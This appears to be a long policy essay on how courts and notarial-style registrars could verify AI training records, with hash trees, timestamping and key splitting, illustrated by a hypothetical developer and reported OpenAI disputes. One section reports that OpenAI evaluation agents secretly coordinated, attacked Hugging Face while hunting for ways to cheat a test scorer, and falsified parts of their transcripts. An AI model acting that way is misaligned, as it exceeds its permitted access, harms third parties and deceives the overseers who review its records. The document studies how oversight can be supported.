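Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, if a qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic files. An examiner computes digests of the original and the copy, and certifies that the two match. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

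The match proves that the copy is identical to the file on Larkfield's disk at the time the examiner copied it. If the examiner made the copy two years after training, the match doesn't show whether someone at Larkfield edited the log in the meantime. The advisory committee that drafted the rule also noted that a certificate establishes only authenticity, so the other side can still object that the content is hearsay or wrong.

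A registrar would use the same technique, but the first digest would be made during training and stored outside Larkfield. American evidence law already accepts the mathematics behind the technique, so the registrar would not have to defend it.

### When the records are gone

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), in its current form since December 2015, covers the loss of electronic records that a party should have kept for a lawsuit. A judge can act under the rule only if the party had a duty to preserve the information because it was in litigation or should have anticipated it, the information was lost, the party failed to take reasonable steps to save it, and it can't be restored or replaced from another source.

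If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm, such as letting both sides present evidence about the loss. The heaviest sanctions require a finding that the party that lost the records intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party. Lawyers call such a presumption an adverse inference, and under this rule even gross carelessness does not justify one.

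Suppose the missing record is the list of files that Larkfield's training program loaded. If an automatic clean-up policy deleted the list six months after release, before anyone had complained, Larkfield would face no sanction under Rule 37(e). If the policy deleted the list after the regulator's first letter because nobody thought to switch the policy off, Larkfield would probably have failed in its duty to preserve it, but the judge could only repair the harm. If a manager read the letter and then ordered the deletion to keep the list out of the case, an adverse inference would be possible.

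The regulator would struggle to tell the second situation from the third. In both, the file is gone and the only evidence of why is Larkfield's internal messages.

A statutory duty to keep records has only a limited effect on this. The committee that drafted the 2015 rule noted that a separate legal duty to preserve information does not necessarily create a duty to preserve it for a particular lawsuit. Larkfield could therefore break the EU's retention rules, and perhaps be fined, without an American judge presuming anything about what the missing file contained.

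French judges have more freedom here. Article 11 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge order a party to produce evidence it holds, with a financial penalty for delay. It also lets the judge draw any conclusion from a party's refusal to cooperate with the court's inquiries, without a separate finding of intent. But French litigants have nothing like the broad American right to demand documents from each other, so the regulator would need to know roughly what to ask for.

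### The Justice Department's question

US federal prosecutors now have written instructions to look at AI records when they assess a company. On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on evaluating compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Attorney General Todd Blanche issued the guidance as a memorandum.

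Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that under a DOJ memorandum, prosecutors should test whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the AI system's actions and of the part people played in its use, including their instructions, their decisions and any warnings. The memorandum's sample questions include whether independent personnel can reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

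The memorandum also gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine. Under this arrangement, an AI provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers, with some exceptions. Companies often choose it for privacy. Prosecutors are to ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks of the particular use, and whether the company kept other evidence.

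The DOJ's guidance on corporate use of AI doesn't require companies to keep any records. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes the department's statement that the guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular "recordkeeping procedure". It affects companies indirectly, because prosecutors consider a company's compliance program when they decide whether to bring charges. A company that can't explain what its AI did may therefore lose credit for its program. According to Smalley, prosecutors may still credit a sound program that failed to prevent misconduct, and finding a problem early enough to fix and report it counts strongly in a company's favour.

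The examples in these accounts concern AI agents at work, such as one that reprices a contract overnight, rather than training runs. But the guidance covers companies that develop AI, and a prosecutor could reasonably ask Larkfield why it kept two years of billing records and deleted the list of its model's training data. Under the guidance, a company should have a reliable account, though nobody outside the company has to keep it. A deposit with a registrar would be one way to support the account, but good internal logs might satisfy a prosecutor just as well.

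### Larkfield's logs before two judges

If the regulator took Larkfield to court, whether in France or before an American federal judge, the regulator would normally have to prove the violation.

The dispute about compute may depend on how long the chips stood idle, since idle time alone could explain the gap between the two figures. The cloud provider's bills show chip-hours but not idle time, which only Larkfield's logs record. The provider's power records might support the logs, but only roughly.

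The French judge would admit the idle-time logs, because the dispute concerns a fact, and would probably appoint an expert to examine them. The expert could check whether the pattern of stalls fits the checkpoint dates and the provider's records. The judge could then accept the logs, reject them or settle on a figure in between, and could consider that Larkfield wrote them and stood to pay a fine.

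In the American court, the form of the record would matter more. Many federal courts hold that data a machine produces without human input is not hearsay, because no person made a statement. The automatic log of stalls could therefore be admitted with a certificate that the system works accurately. A weekly report on idle chips that engineers used to plan their work would probably qualify as a business record. A new calculation requested by Larkfield's lawyers after the regulator's letter arrived would face the objection from *Palmer*, even if it contained the same figure. An expert witness could still present the calculation and answer questions about it.

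To show that it did not use the gene sequences, Larkfield would want to point out that its data list names no such folder. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(7) lets a party use a missing entry to show that something did not happen, provided that the company regularly kept records of that kind. The opponent can again argue that the records are untrustworthy. A list that the program wrote as it loaded each file would be strong evidence, but a list of what the staff planned to use would be much weaker, as the Apertus team's faulty first run showed. The French judge would have no special rule to apply, but would presumably see the same difference.

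The former employee could testify in either court and might be believed. But without a supporting document, the regulator would be asking a judge to trust one person's memory over a list that Larkfield had controlled for two years. If the list no longer existed, the American judge could hold its absence against Larkfield only with proof that Larkfield had destroyed it to keep it from the regulator. If Larkfield had instead been careless after the dispute began, the judge could order some lesser remedy.

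## What happened when outsiders had to rely on a developer's records?

In the Larkfield example, the regulator depends on whatever the company chose to keep. Outsiders have been in much the same position in three real cases where OpenAI held the records: an attack by AI agents on another company, a copyright lawsuit, and a dispute over credit for a mathematical proof. All three cases involve OpenAI, so they can't be used to compare it with other developers.

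### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working through a task on its own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 of them managed to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and the agents were mostly looking for information about the test's automatic scorer that would help them cheat.

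Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face where the attack had probably come from.

Nobody disputed that the attack had happened, but it was still unclear why the agents had joined in, how they had worked together and whether they had tried to hide it. The evidence was on OpenAI's computers, in the agents' messages and in transcripts of each agent's actions and written reasoning.

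OpenAI let three outsiders examine it: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

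OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI chose the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not fetch data from OpenAI's systems, so they requested datasets and OpenAI's staff collected them. The investigators also interviewed nine researchers. They could not question the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.

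OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators state at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but the investigators had seen what was removed.

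The original plan was a single visit of two days. OpenAI invited the three back twice, and each time they substantially rewrote their report.

| Visit (2026) | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | How complete the transcripts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then the full 1.2 million late on the last day | The investigators couldn't tell |
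| 5–6 August | The same 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30% of the agents' activity, by OpenAI's later count |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A little over 90% of activity on the board |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. This was a sensible way to find the attack quickly, but it missed most of what the agents had done. The investigators discovered the gap when they drew 100 of the messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six.

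The message board worked like a notary's index to the transcripts, because a message with no matching transcript showed that one was missing. If OpenAI had supplied only the transcripts, the investigators would have found it much harder to work out how many they lacked.

On 3 August the investigators had asked for a broader set of data. They offered to publish without it as long as they could disclose the gap, and OpenAI accepted because assembling the data would take much longer. But by the third visit, OpenAI had gathered a nearly complete set with a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators repeated their test on 100 new messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had written them, and another six to an agent in the set.

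The fuller data changed the findings. After the second visit, Wijk and colleagues were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. On the third, they could work out which agents had written and read which messages, and in what order the large joint projects had happened. A recurring word on the board, which they had taken for a phase of one project, turned out to be an agent's name, usually referring to an agent that had assigned work to many of the others. They also learned that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

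The outside investigators call OpenAI "very forthcoming" and say that the exercise set an "excellent precedent" for outside investigations. They also admit that their worry about making other developers less willing to bring in outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. A French notary who records a land sale has less reason to worry about discouraging future clients, because the parties to a sale need a notary whether they like the result or not.

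The investigation had other limits, which the report acknowledges. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators overlooked for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. The investigators also relied on a copy of the message board that OpenAI had made on 20 July, a week after the attack. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board before then, but could not rule it out.

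All of these records came from evaluation runs, in which OpenAI tests a model. Earlier incidents during training were out of scope, as was how training had produced the behaviour.

The public's knowledge of those incidents comes from OpenAI's own report. Agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in May, and an internal team noticed some of this around 26 May. The research model behind most of the attack was trained while such a message board existed. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using a message board during a test, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. This admission is easier to believe because it goes against OpenAI's interest, but Wijk and colleagues had no chance to check the rest of the account.

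If OpenAI had sent a registrar a numbered entry for each run, with a digest of its transcript, as soon as the run ended, the investigators could have compared the first 80 transcripts with those entries on the first evening and asked for the rest. Daily digests of the message board would have shown whether anyone had altered old messages before 20 July.

But a digest of a falsified transcript only shows whether the falsified version has changed since the digest was made. The investigators would still have needed AI agents to read the material, and OpenAI would still have set the scope and made the redactions. A register limited to training runs would have covered the training incidents in May, which outsiders may want to examine next, but not these transcripts.

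### The New York Times lawsuit

The investigators at OpenAI were guests, and their host wanted many of the same answers. In a lawsuit, the outsiders are opponents.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of its articles to build their models. Other news publishers later brought similar cases. OpenAI argues that training on published text is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. The publishers want to know how much of their work went into the training data and how often ChatGPT reproduces it for users, but OpenAI holds the datasets and the logs of users' conversations.

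On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it handled this evidence. In their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they accuse OpenAI of hiding search tools and deleting logs.

In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it did not "currently have tools" to search its training data efficiently. The publishers' lawyers and experts had to run their own searches on laptops in a room that OpenAI provided in San Francisco. In May 2025, an OpenAI employee stated under oath that the company had no existing means of searching a large set of conversations for particular content. The publishers allege that both statements were false. They say OpenAI had already searched for their articles in an internal effort called Project Giraffe, and held a set of 78 million conversations with the personal details removed. They say the same employee revealed this in April 2026, when their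 lawyers questioned him again.

The publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversation logs after the lawsuit began, some of them after a judge had ordered it to stop. Many were from chats that users had deleted themselves or chosen not to save. The publishers also say that OpenAI compressed tens of billions more, which made them unsearchable.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on a sample of 20 million conversations that it handed over. They also want the jury to be told, as an established fact, that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying. They are asking OpenAI to pay their legal costs for this part of the case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that much of the employee's testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion. Outside readers can therefore see what the publishers allege, but not the main evidence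 for it.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the accusations "blatantly false" and said the Times was still trying to invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI filed its formal reply in August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) quotes its argument that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case". OpenAI also says the publishers based the motion on practices that are routine in heavily contested lawsuits, according to Mealey’s *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

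The judges have decided less than either side's statements suggest. In May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the OpenAI copyright litigation, ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where users had asked for deletion (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order*, 2025). OpenAI objected that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the few it had deleted could add little (*In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.16.25 Order*, 2025).

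The publishers had wanted 120 million conversations but agreed to start with 20 million. When OpenAI refused to hand over the whole sample, Wang ordered it to, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026. News Plaintiffs quote Wang as saying that OpenAI had either changed its mind or never intended to produce the logs, and that either would reflect badly on the company. The sample contained 19 billion redactions, which by their account led Wang to call it "unusable". OpenAI says it masked the data to protect its users.

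In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. She put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

None of these orders decides whether OpenAI lied about its search tools or destroyed logs to keep them from the publishers. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the July motion. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a running list of filings and orders, lists no such ruling, but it also omits the March order.

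A smaller dispute from November 2024 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such accusations. The publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines set aside for them. OpenAI says that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup and had wrongly saved its results on a temporary drive, so the Times only needed to run the searches again. Law360's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined Discovery; Judge Denies Motion To Compel* (2024) describes the question as whether the evidence was deleted or merely reformatted. The training data was intact on either account, but only OpenAI's machine could show what had happened.

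### The deleted book datasets

Authors including George R.R. Martin and John Grisham are suing OpenAI in the same consolidated proceedings. They allege that it trained models on pirated books from LibGen, an online library that courts have twice ordered shut down. According to a news report on ArcaMax, OpenAI deleted two datasets, Books1 and Books2, in 2022, a year before the first of the lawsuits. People involved in the case believe the datasets held more than 100,000 books.

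The two sides agree that OpenAI deleted the datasets but disagree about why. OpenAI first attributed the deletion to "non-use", and later maintained that its reasons were confidential legal advice. Class Plaintiffs (2025), a brief for the authors, accuses OpenAI of having "deleted the evidence". Wang described the two datasets as the only training data that OpenAI says it has ever deleted, according to Briefly's *NYC judge*. It is reasonable to ask why OpenAI deleted only these two, although a company might well delete an unused dataset to save space.

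OpenAI's messages with its lawyers probably show why it deleted the data. Wang ordered the company to hand them over, ruling that its changing explanations had undermined its claim to confidentiality. At a hearing in January 2026, Stein said the changes were "not a good look" but that the messages might still be protected, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports. He reversed Wang's order in February, finding that OpenAI had not given up its right to keep the messages confidential, according to MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026). His decision concerned confidentiality and left open the reason for the deletion. The authors plan a separate motion over the lost data. The date of the deletion may matter a great deal there, because the federal rule on lost electronic records applies only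 once a company should expect a lawsuit.

A deposit would have helped the authors most. If OpenAI had left a sealed list of the files in Books1 and Books2 with a registrar when it assembled the datasets, the list would have survived the deletion, and a judge could have opened it to see which titles it included. Digests alone would have been less useful. With a separate digest for each book, an author could have computed the digest of a copy of the same pirated file and looked for a match. But if OpenAI had converted the books to plain text before computing the digests, none would have matched. A single digest of each whole dataset would have shown little more than that OpenAI once had a file of that name.

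The publishers could have used a similar list of the web pages in the training data. A court-appointed expert could have counted the pages from the Times's website without anyone travelling to San Francisco, although articles copied to other sites would have been harder to find.

ChatGPT conversations are part of a training run only if OpenAI trains on them, and its privacy objection would be even stronger if it had to give them to an outside keeper. A register might still have listed the set of 78 million conversations, if that set existed as the publishers allege, and the publishers would then have known what to ask for. But the court could not have used the register to learn how easily OpenAI could search the set, or to read the company's messages with its lawyers.

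### Credit for the Navier–Stokes proof

The third case is about who had an idea first. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics asks whether their solutions can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

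A computer has checked the proof, so the dispute is only about where the method came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

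On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of their own that needs no outside force. Terence Tao (2026) discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. The proof makes their claim to have been working seriously on the problem more credible, but it can't establish what they knew in August or what OpenAI had heard.

OpenAI's statement about the prompts covers only some of the ways the method could have reached the agents, and testing each way would require different records.

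| Possible origin of the method | Record that would test it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned it from Buckmaster's prompts in training | The date of the checkpoint that the agents used, and the list of data loaded before then | OpenAI |
| The agents came across the prompts or a draft while working | Logs of the files and websites they opened | OpenAI |
| Staff heard about the method and passed it on | The agents' instructions, and staff messages from the weeks before | OpenAI |
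| The agents found it themselves | Transcripts from the point where the idea first appears | OpenAI |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge had it before OpenAI did | Their dated drafts and correspondence | The two mathematicians |

A deposit could have settled the first of these possibilities without anyone seeing the parameters or reading the prompts. If OpenAI had registered a digest of the model's final checkpoint before Buckmaster began using the coding tool, and could show that the agents ran on that checkpoint, the prompts could not have been in the training data. If the checkpoint was newer, the answer would depend on the list of data that the program loaded, and on whether OpenAI had deposited that list too.

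The allegation that OpenAI heard about the work is much harder to test, because a spoken remark leaves no file. The agents' instructions might contain a hint of the work, and a deposit would at least show that nobody had rewritten them after the dispute began. But even if the instructions contained no hint, the person who wrote them might still have heard about the work.

Buckmaster and Alpöge could also have protected themselves by depositing a draft with a notary over the summer. That would have established the draft's date, but it would not have proved that anyone at OpenAI had read it.

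## How could training records be deposited without revealing trade secrets?

OpenAI would have had good reasons not to hand its datasets, checkpoints and transcripts to an outside custodian. Anyone who steals a checkpoint has the model, and the settings and data lists show how to build the next one. Larkfield would be just as reluctant. But a registrar can establish the date and content of a file without reading it, and for most training records it doesn't need a copy. Larkfield could deposit digests of nearly everything, plus encrypted copies of the small records that would matter most if its own copies disappeared.

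### The digital safety-deposit box

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts with the laboratory notebook. Scientists write dated entries on numbered, sewn-in pages and leave no blanks, and some have a notary public stamp the notebook regularly. If a rival later claims the same idea, the notebook shows who had it first. A digital file has no pages or ink, so someone can change it without leaving a trace.

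The simplest substitute is what Haber and Stornetta call a "digital safety-deposit box". The client sends the file to a service, which records the date and keeps a copy. They find four problems with this: the service can read the file, long files are expensive to send and store, the service may damage or lose its copy, and it may certify a false date to help a client.

Sending a digest instead of the file removes the first two problems. If the service also returns a signed receipt with the digest and the date, the client can immediately check that both are correct, and the service no longer has to store anything. A dishonest service is harder to deal with.

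### A procedure in seven steps

The steps below were devised for this comparison. No registrar follows them, but each has a precedent in notarial practice or in a published technical scheme.

1. Announce the run. Before training starts, Larkfield gives the registrar the expected dates and compute and the location of the cluster, and deposits digests of the settings and the planned data list. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests this kind of advance commitment, because a developer who doesn't yet know how the run will go can't tailor a false account to fit it.
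2. Receive a serial number. The registrar enters the run in its index under the next free number, as a notary does with a deed. Every later deposit carries that number.
3. Deposit at fixed intervals. At the end of each day, Larkfield sends one digest that covers the day's logs, the list of data loaded, and any checkpoints, test reports and approvals. It does this even if the cluster stood idle, so that a missing day is visible. Haber and Stornetta proposed a daily deposit like this for ordinary business documents.
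4. Receive a signed and dated receipt. The receipt contains the run's number, the deposit's number, the digest and the time, much like the certificates in Haber and Stornetta's scheme.
5. Close the run. Larkfield declares the run finished or abandoned and makes a last deposit. The closing fingerprint in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* is a good model. It includes digests of the dataset and of the first and last parameters, the number of entries, and the end of the chain that links them.
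6. Retain. Larkfield keeps the files behind the digests for a set period, perhaps the ten years that the EU's Code of Practice sets for technical documentation. The registrar keeps the index for longer. This step comes mostly from notarial practice.
7. Produce on demand. In a dispute, Larkfield hands over the file, and the registrar or a court's expert checks its digest against the receipt. If the file is still secret, they can do this inside a "trusted cluster", which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes as a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world.

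The first step works badly for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own data during training and nobody can list that data in advance. Larkfield could instead announce the tasks and the scoring program, then deposit the data day by day.

Regular deposits also protect documents that Haber and Stornetta call "tamper-unpredictable", meaning that the knowledge or motive to falsify them appears only long after they are written. An engineer who loads a folder in March may not know that a regulator will ask about it two years later, and by then the engineer can't change the digest of the March list. Regular deposits don't help if the engineer knows in March that the folder is forbidden and leaves it off the list before the first deposit.

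A receipt also gives only the latest date the file could have been written. It proves that Tuesday's log existed by Tuesday evening, but Larkfield could have written it weeks earlier. Haber and Stornetta therefore treat a time-stamp as evidence only that nobody has backdated the document.

### One root for a million log files

If Larkfield's machines write a million log files in a day, the files' digests would take up 32 megabytes. Larkfield could easily send that much, but a hash tree combines them into a single 32-byte digest.

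For a tree of eight files, the program first computes a digest of each file, h₁ to h₈. It then joins h₁ and h₂ and computes a digest of the result, h₁₂, and does the same for the other three pairs. It repeats this step on the four new digests to get h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, and on those two to get a single digest called the root. Larkfield deposits only the root.

Two years later, Larkfield wants to prove that file 3 was part of the deposit. It hands over the file along with h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The court's expert computes h₃ from the file, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get h₁₂₃₄, and combines h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆₇₈. If the final hash matches the root on the receipt, file 3 was part of the deposit. The expert learns nothing about what the other seven files contain.

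Each doubling of the number of files adds one digest to the proof, so a proof for one file in a million (about 2^20) takes about 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta introduced trees for this purpose in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992) because checking a long chain of receipts one at a time was slow.

The proof shows that a file was in the deposit, but not that Larkfield deposited every file. The deposit should therefore include a manifest listing each machine and hour, so an inspector can see whether a log is missing.

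### If the registrar helps the developer

Suppose Larkfield writes a new data list after the dispute begins, and a corrupt registrar agrees to date it to March. Haber and Stornetta guard against this by linking the receipts. Each receipt contains its own number, client, time and digest. It also contains the time, client and digest from the receipt before it, and a digest of that receipt's link. To insert an entry in March, the registrar would have to change every receipt since then, and other developers already hold those.

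A suspicious judge could ask the next developer in the sequence for its receipt, then the one after that. The only way left to cheat is to fake a run of receipts longer than the judge is willing to check. The links show only that an entry was made between the one before it and the one after it, so the method works best when deposits are frequent. If a dozen developers each made one deposit a day at evenly spaced times, the entries on either side of any deposit would be four hours apart.

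Bayer and colleagues suggest combining a day's deposits into one root hash and printing it in a newspaper. Libraries keep copies of the newspaper, and nobody can alter them all.

The best-known system of this kind on the internet protects website certificates. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates to show that a site belongs to its claimed owner. If an authority issues one to the wrong person, that person could impersonate a bank. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes public logs to which authorities submit every certificate, so that the bank can watch for certificates it never ordered. Browsers can refuse a certificate that has no signed timestamp from a log, so authorities have a strong reason to submit them.

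Each log is a hash tree to which its operator can only add entries. The operator can prove that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged by providing a few digests, at most 21 for a log of a million entries.

A dishonest log can still show one version to Larkfield and another to the regulator. Laurie and colleagues concede that this would get around the checks, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. A register of training runs could make this fraud risky by having the developers, the regulator and a few newspapers all save the daily root. Any two of them could then compare their 32-byte copies to check that the log had shown them the same version.

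A certificate log publishes the certificates themselves, so the bank can spot a false one. An entry in a training register, however, would be only a digest, and nobody outside Larkfield could tell from it that the data list was wrong.

### The SCITT standard

In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a general design for such registers. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes registering a statement as "akin to a notarization procedure". The design was written with software in mind, and a statement might be a list of a program's components or the result of a security test.

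The company signs the statement and sends it to a "transparency service", which does the registrar's job. The service checks who is submitting the statement, verifies the signature and applies its own published rules. It then adds the statement to a record that nobody can rewrite and returns a receipt. The service has to enter its rules in the same record, so everyone can see when it relaxes them.

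If a statement is too long or too sensitive to send, the company can register a digest of it instead. It can also encrypt what it sends. The service doesn't have to understand the content, so it is more like a notary recording a sealed envelope than one reading a deed aloud to the parties.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that a company can register a false statement or register only some of its statements. They advise users to reject any statement without a receipt from a service those users trust. A regulator could likewise give little weight to any Larkfield log without a receipt.

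Some tools for AI training already fit this design. The Ghent platform built by Vandendriessche and colleagues writes its signed list of digests in the in-toto format, one of those SCITT suggests. A verifier can upload a dataset or model with the list to check whether the digests match. The IETF's *SCRAPI* (2026), the standard web interface for submitting statements and collecting receipts, was still a draft in May 2026.

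*Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) proposes a record format specifically for AI. It is one person's draft, which the IETF has not adopted as a standard, and it covers systems in use rather than training runs. Neither SCITT nor Reilly's draft specifies what an entry for a training run should contain, so a registrar would have to write that rule.

### Three forms of deposit

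A registrar could accept a digest of the training records, an encrypted file or a readable file. Each has a notarial counterpart, and the differences between them matter most if Larkfield destroys its own copy.

| Form | Notarial counterpart | What the registrar holds | What the deposit proves if the developer destroys its copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest only | A deed *en brevet*, where the party keeps the only original | 32 bytes, a date and a label | That the developer deposited those 32 bytes under that label on that date |
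| Sealed deposit | The sealed will | An encrypted file | The full content, if the key still works and the developer sealed the right file |
| Open deposit | The ordinary original in the notary's archive | A readable file | The full content, from which the registrar can issue certified copies |

Once the file is gone, nobody can tell what its digest stood for, or even whether the file existed. Haber and Stornetta say that if the client can't produce the document, the time-stamp is invalid. This rule is reasonable for an inventor, who wants to prove something and will take care of the notebook. In the Larkfield dispute, however, the regulator needs the file. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme in which a committee checks samples of a training run, assumes that the training company keeps its evidence available. It also doesn't keep the data private during a dispute.

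A sealed deposit would survive the destruction of Larkfield's copy. The registrar should also record a digest of the unencrypted file. When the deposit is opened, the court could then check that the sealed file is the one Larkfield had been showing to auditors.

An open deposit gives the strongest proof but exposes the most. The nearest proposal, which covers training data, is in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023). It calls for a national public trust to collect data from the internet and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The trust is meant to spread the profits of AI more widely, but it would also give an outsider its own copy of the data from the start. It would not hold a developer's settings, checkpoints or approvals.

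Larkfield would probably use all three methods. It could leave the announcement open, at least to the registrar, and deposit the settings, data lists and approvals sealed. For most of the checkpoints, it would have to deposit digests instead because the files are so large.

### Splitting the key

The key to a sealed deposit should be divided among several holders so that no single one can open the file. If Larkfield alone had the key, it could lose it or refuse to use it, and if the registrar had the key, its staff could read Larkfield's secrets.

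Suppose the key is the number 7. It becomes the starting height of a straight line that rises by the same randomly chosen amount at each step, say 5. The line's heights at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 12, 17 and 22. Larkfield gets the first height, the registrar the second and a court the third. Any two of them can reconstruct the line together. Larkfield and the registrar, for example, can subtract 12 from 17 to find the rise, 5, and then subtract 5 from 12 to get the key, 7. One holder alone can't work out the key, because a line from any starting height could pass through a single point.

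Real systems use much larger numbers and a kind of clock arithmetic, so one share reveals nothing about the key. To require three holders instead of two, the system uses a parabola instead of a line. If any three of five shares are enough, the deposit can still be opened after two shares are lost, and two dishonest holders can't open it on their own.

Larkfield might hand out key shares that don't combine into a working key, by accident or on purpose. It would be safer for the other holders to create a pair of keys themselves and give Larkfield only the one that locks files. They could test the unlocking key on a harmless file before the training run begins.

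### Which files are worth keeping

A thousand checkpoints would fill 14 petabytes, while their digests would fill 32 kilobytes. The other records are much smaller than the checkpoints. Engineers usually estimate that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data. If Larkfield's model uses all of its trillion parameters for every token, 8 × 10²⁵ operations would cover about 13 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, the entire training data, in the order the program read it, would take up about 53 terabytes, which is less than four checkpoints.

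Larkfield could therefore afford to keep all of its data, and a registrar could store an encrypted copy. The data would also be the most useful record in the dispute over the gene sequences, because an expert could search it for those sequences.

Larkfield could delete files that a program can reproduce exactly. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* suggests separating repeatable steps, such as preparing the data, from the training itself. An outsider can rerun these steps and compare digests. Larkfield could keep the raw text and the scripts, and delete the prepared data once its digest was in the register. The register would also need only a short random number in place of the first checkpoint, if Larkfield generates the starting parameters from that number with a published formula.

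The later checkpoints are harder to replace, because rerunning a long stretch of training doesn't give exactly the same result. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on the further training of proprietary models, divides a run into blocks and stores only the states at their boundaries. A checker starts from one stored state and recomputes the training up to the next. Neighbouring blocks share a boundary, so one stored state serves two blocks.

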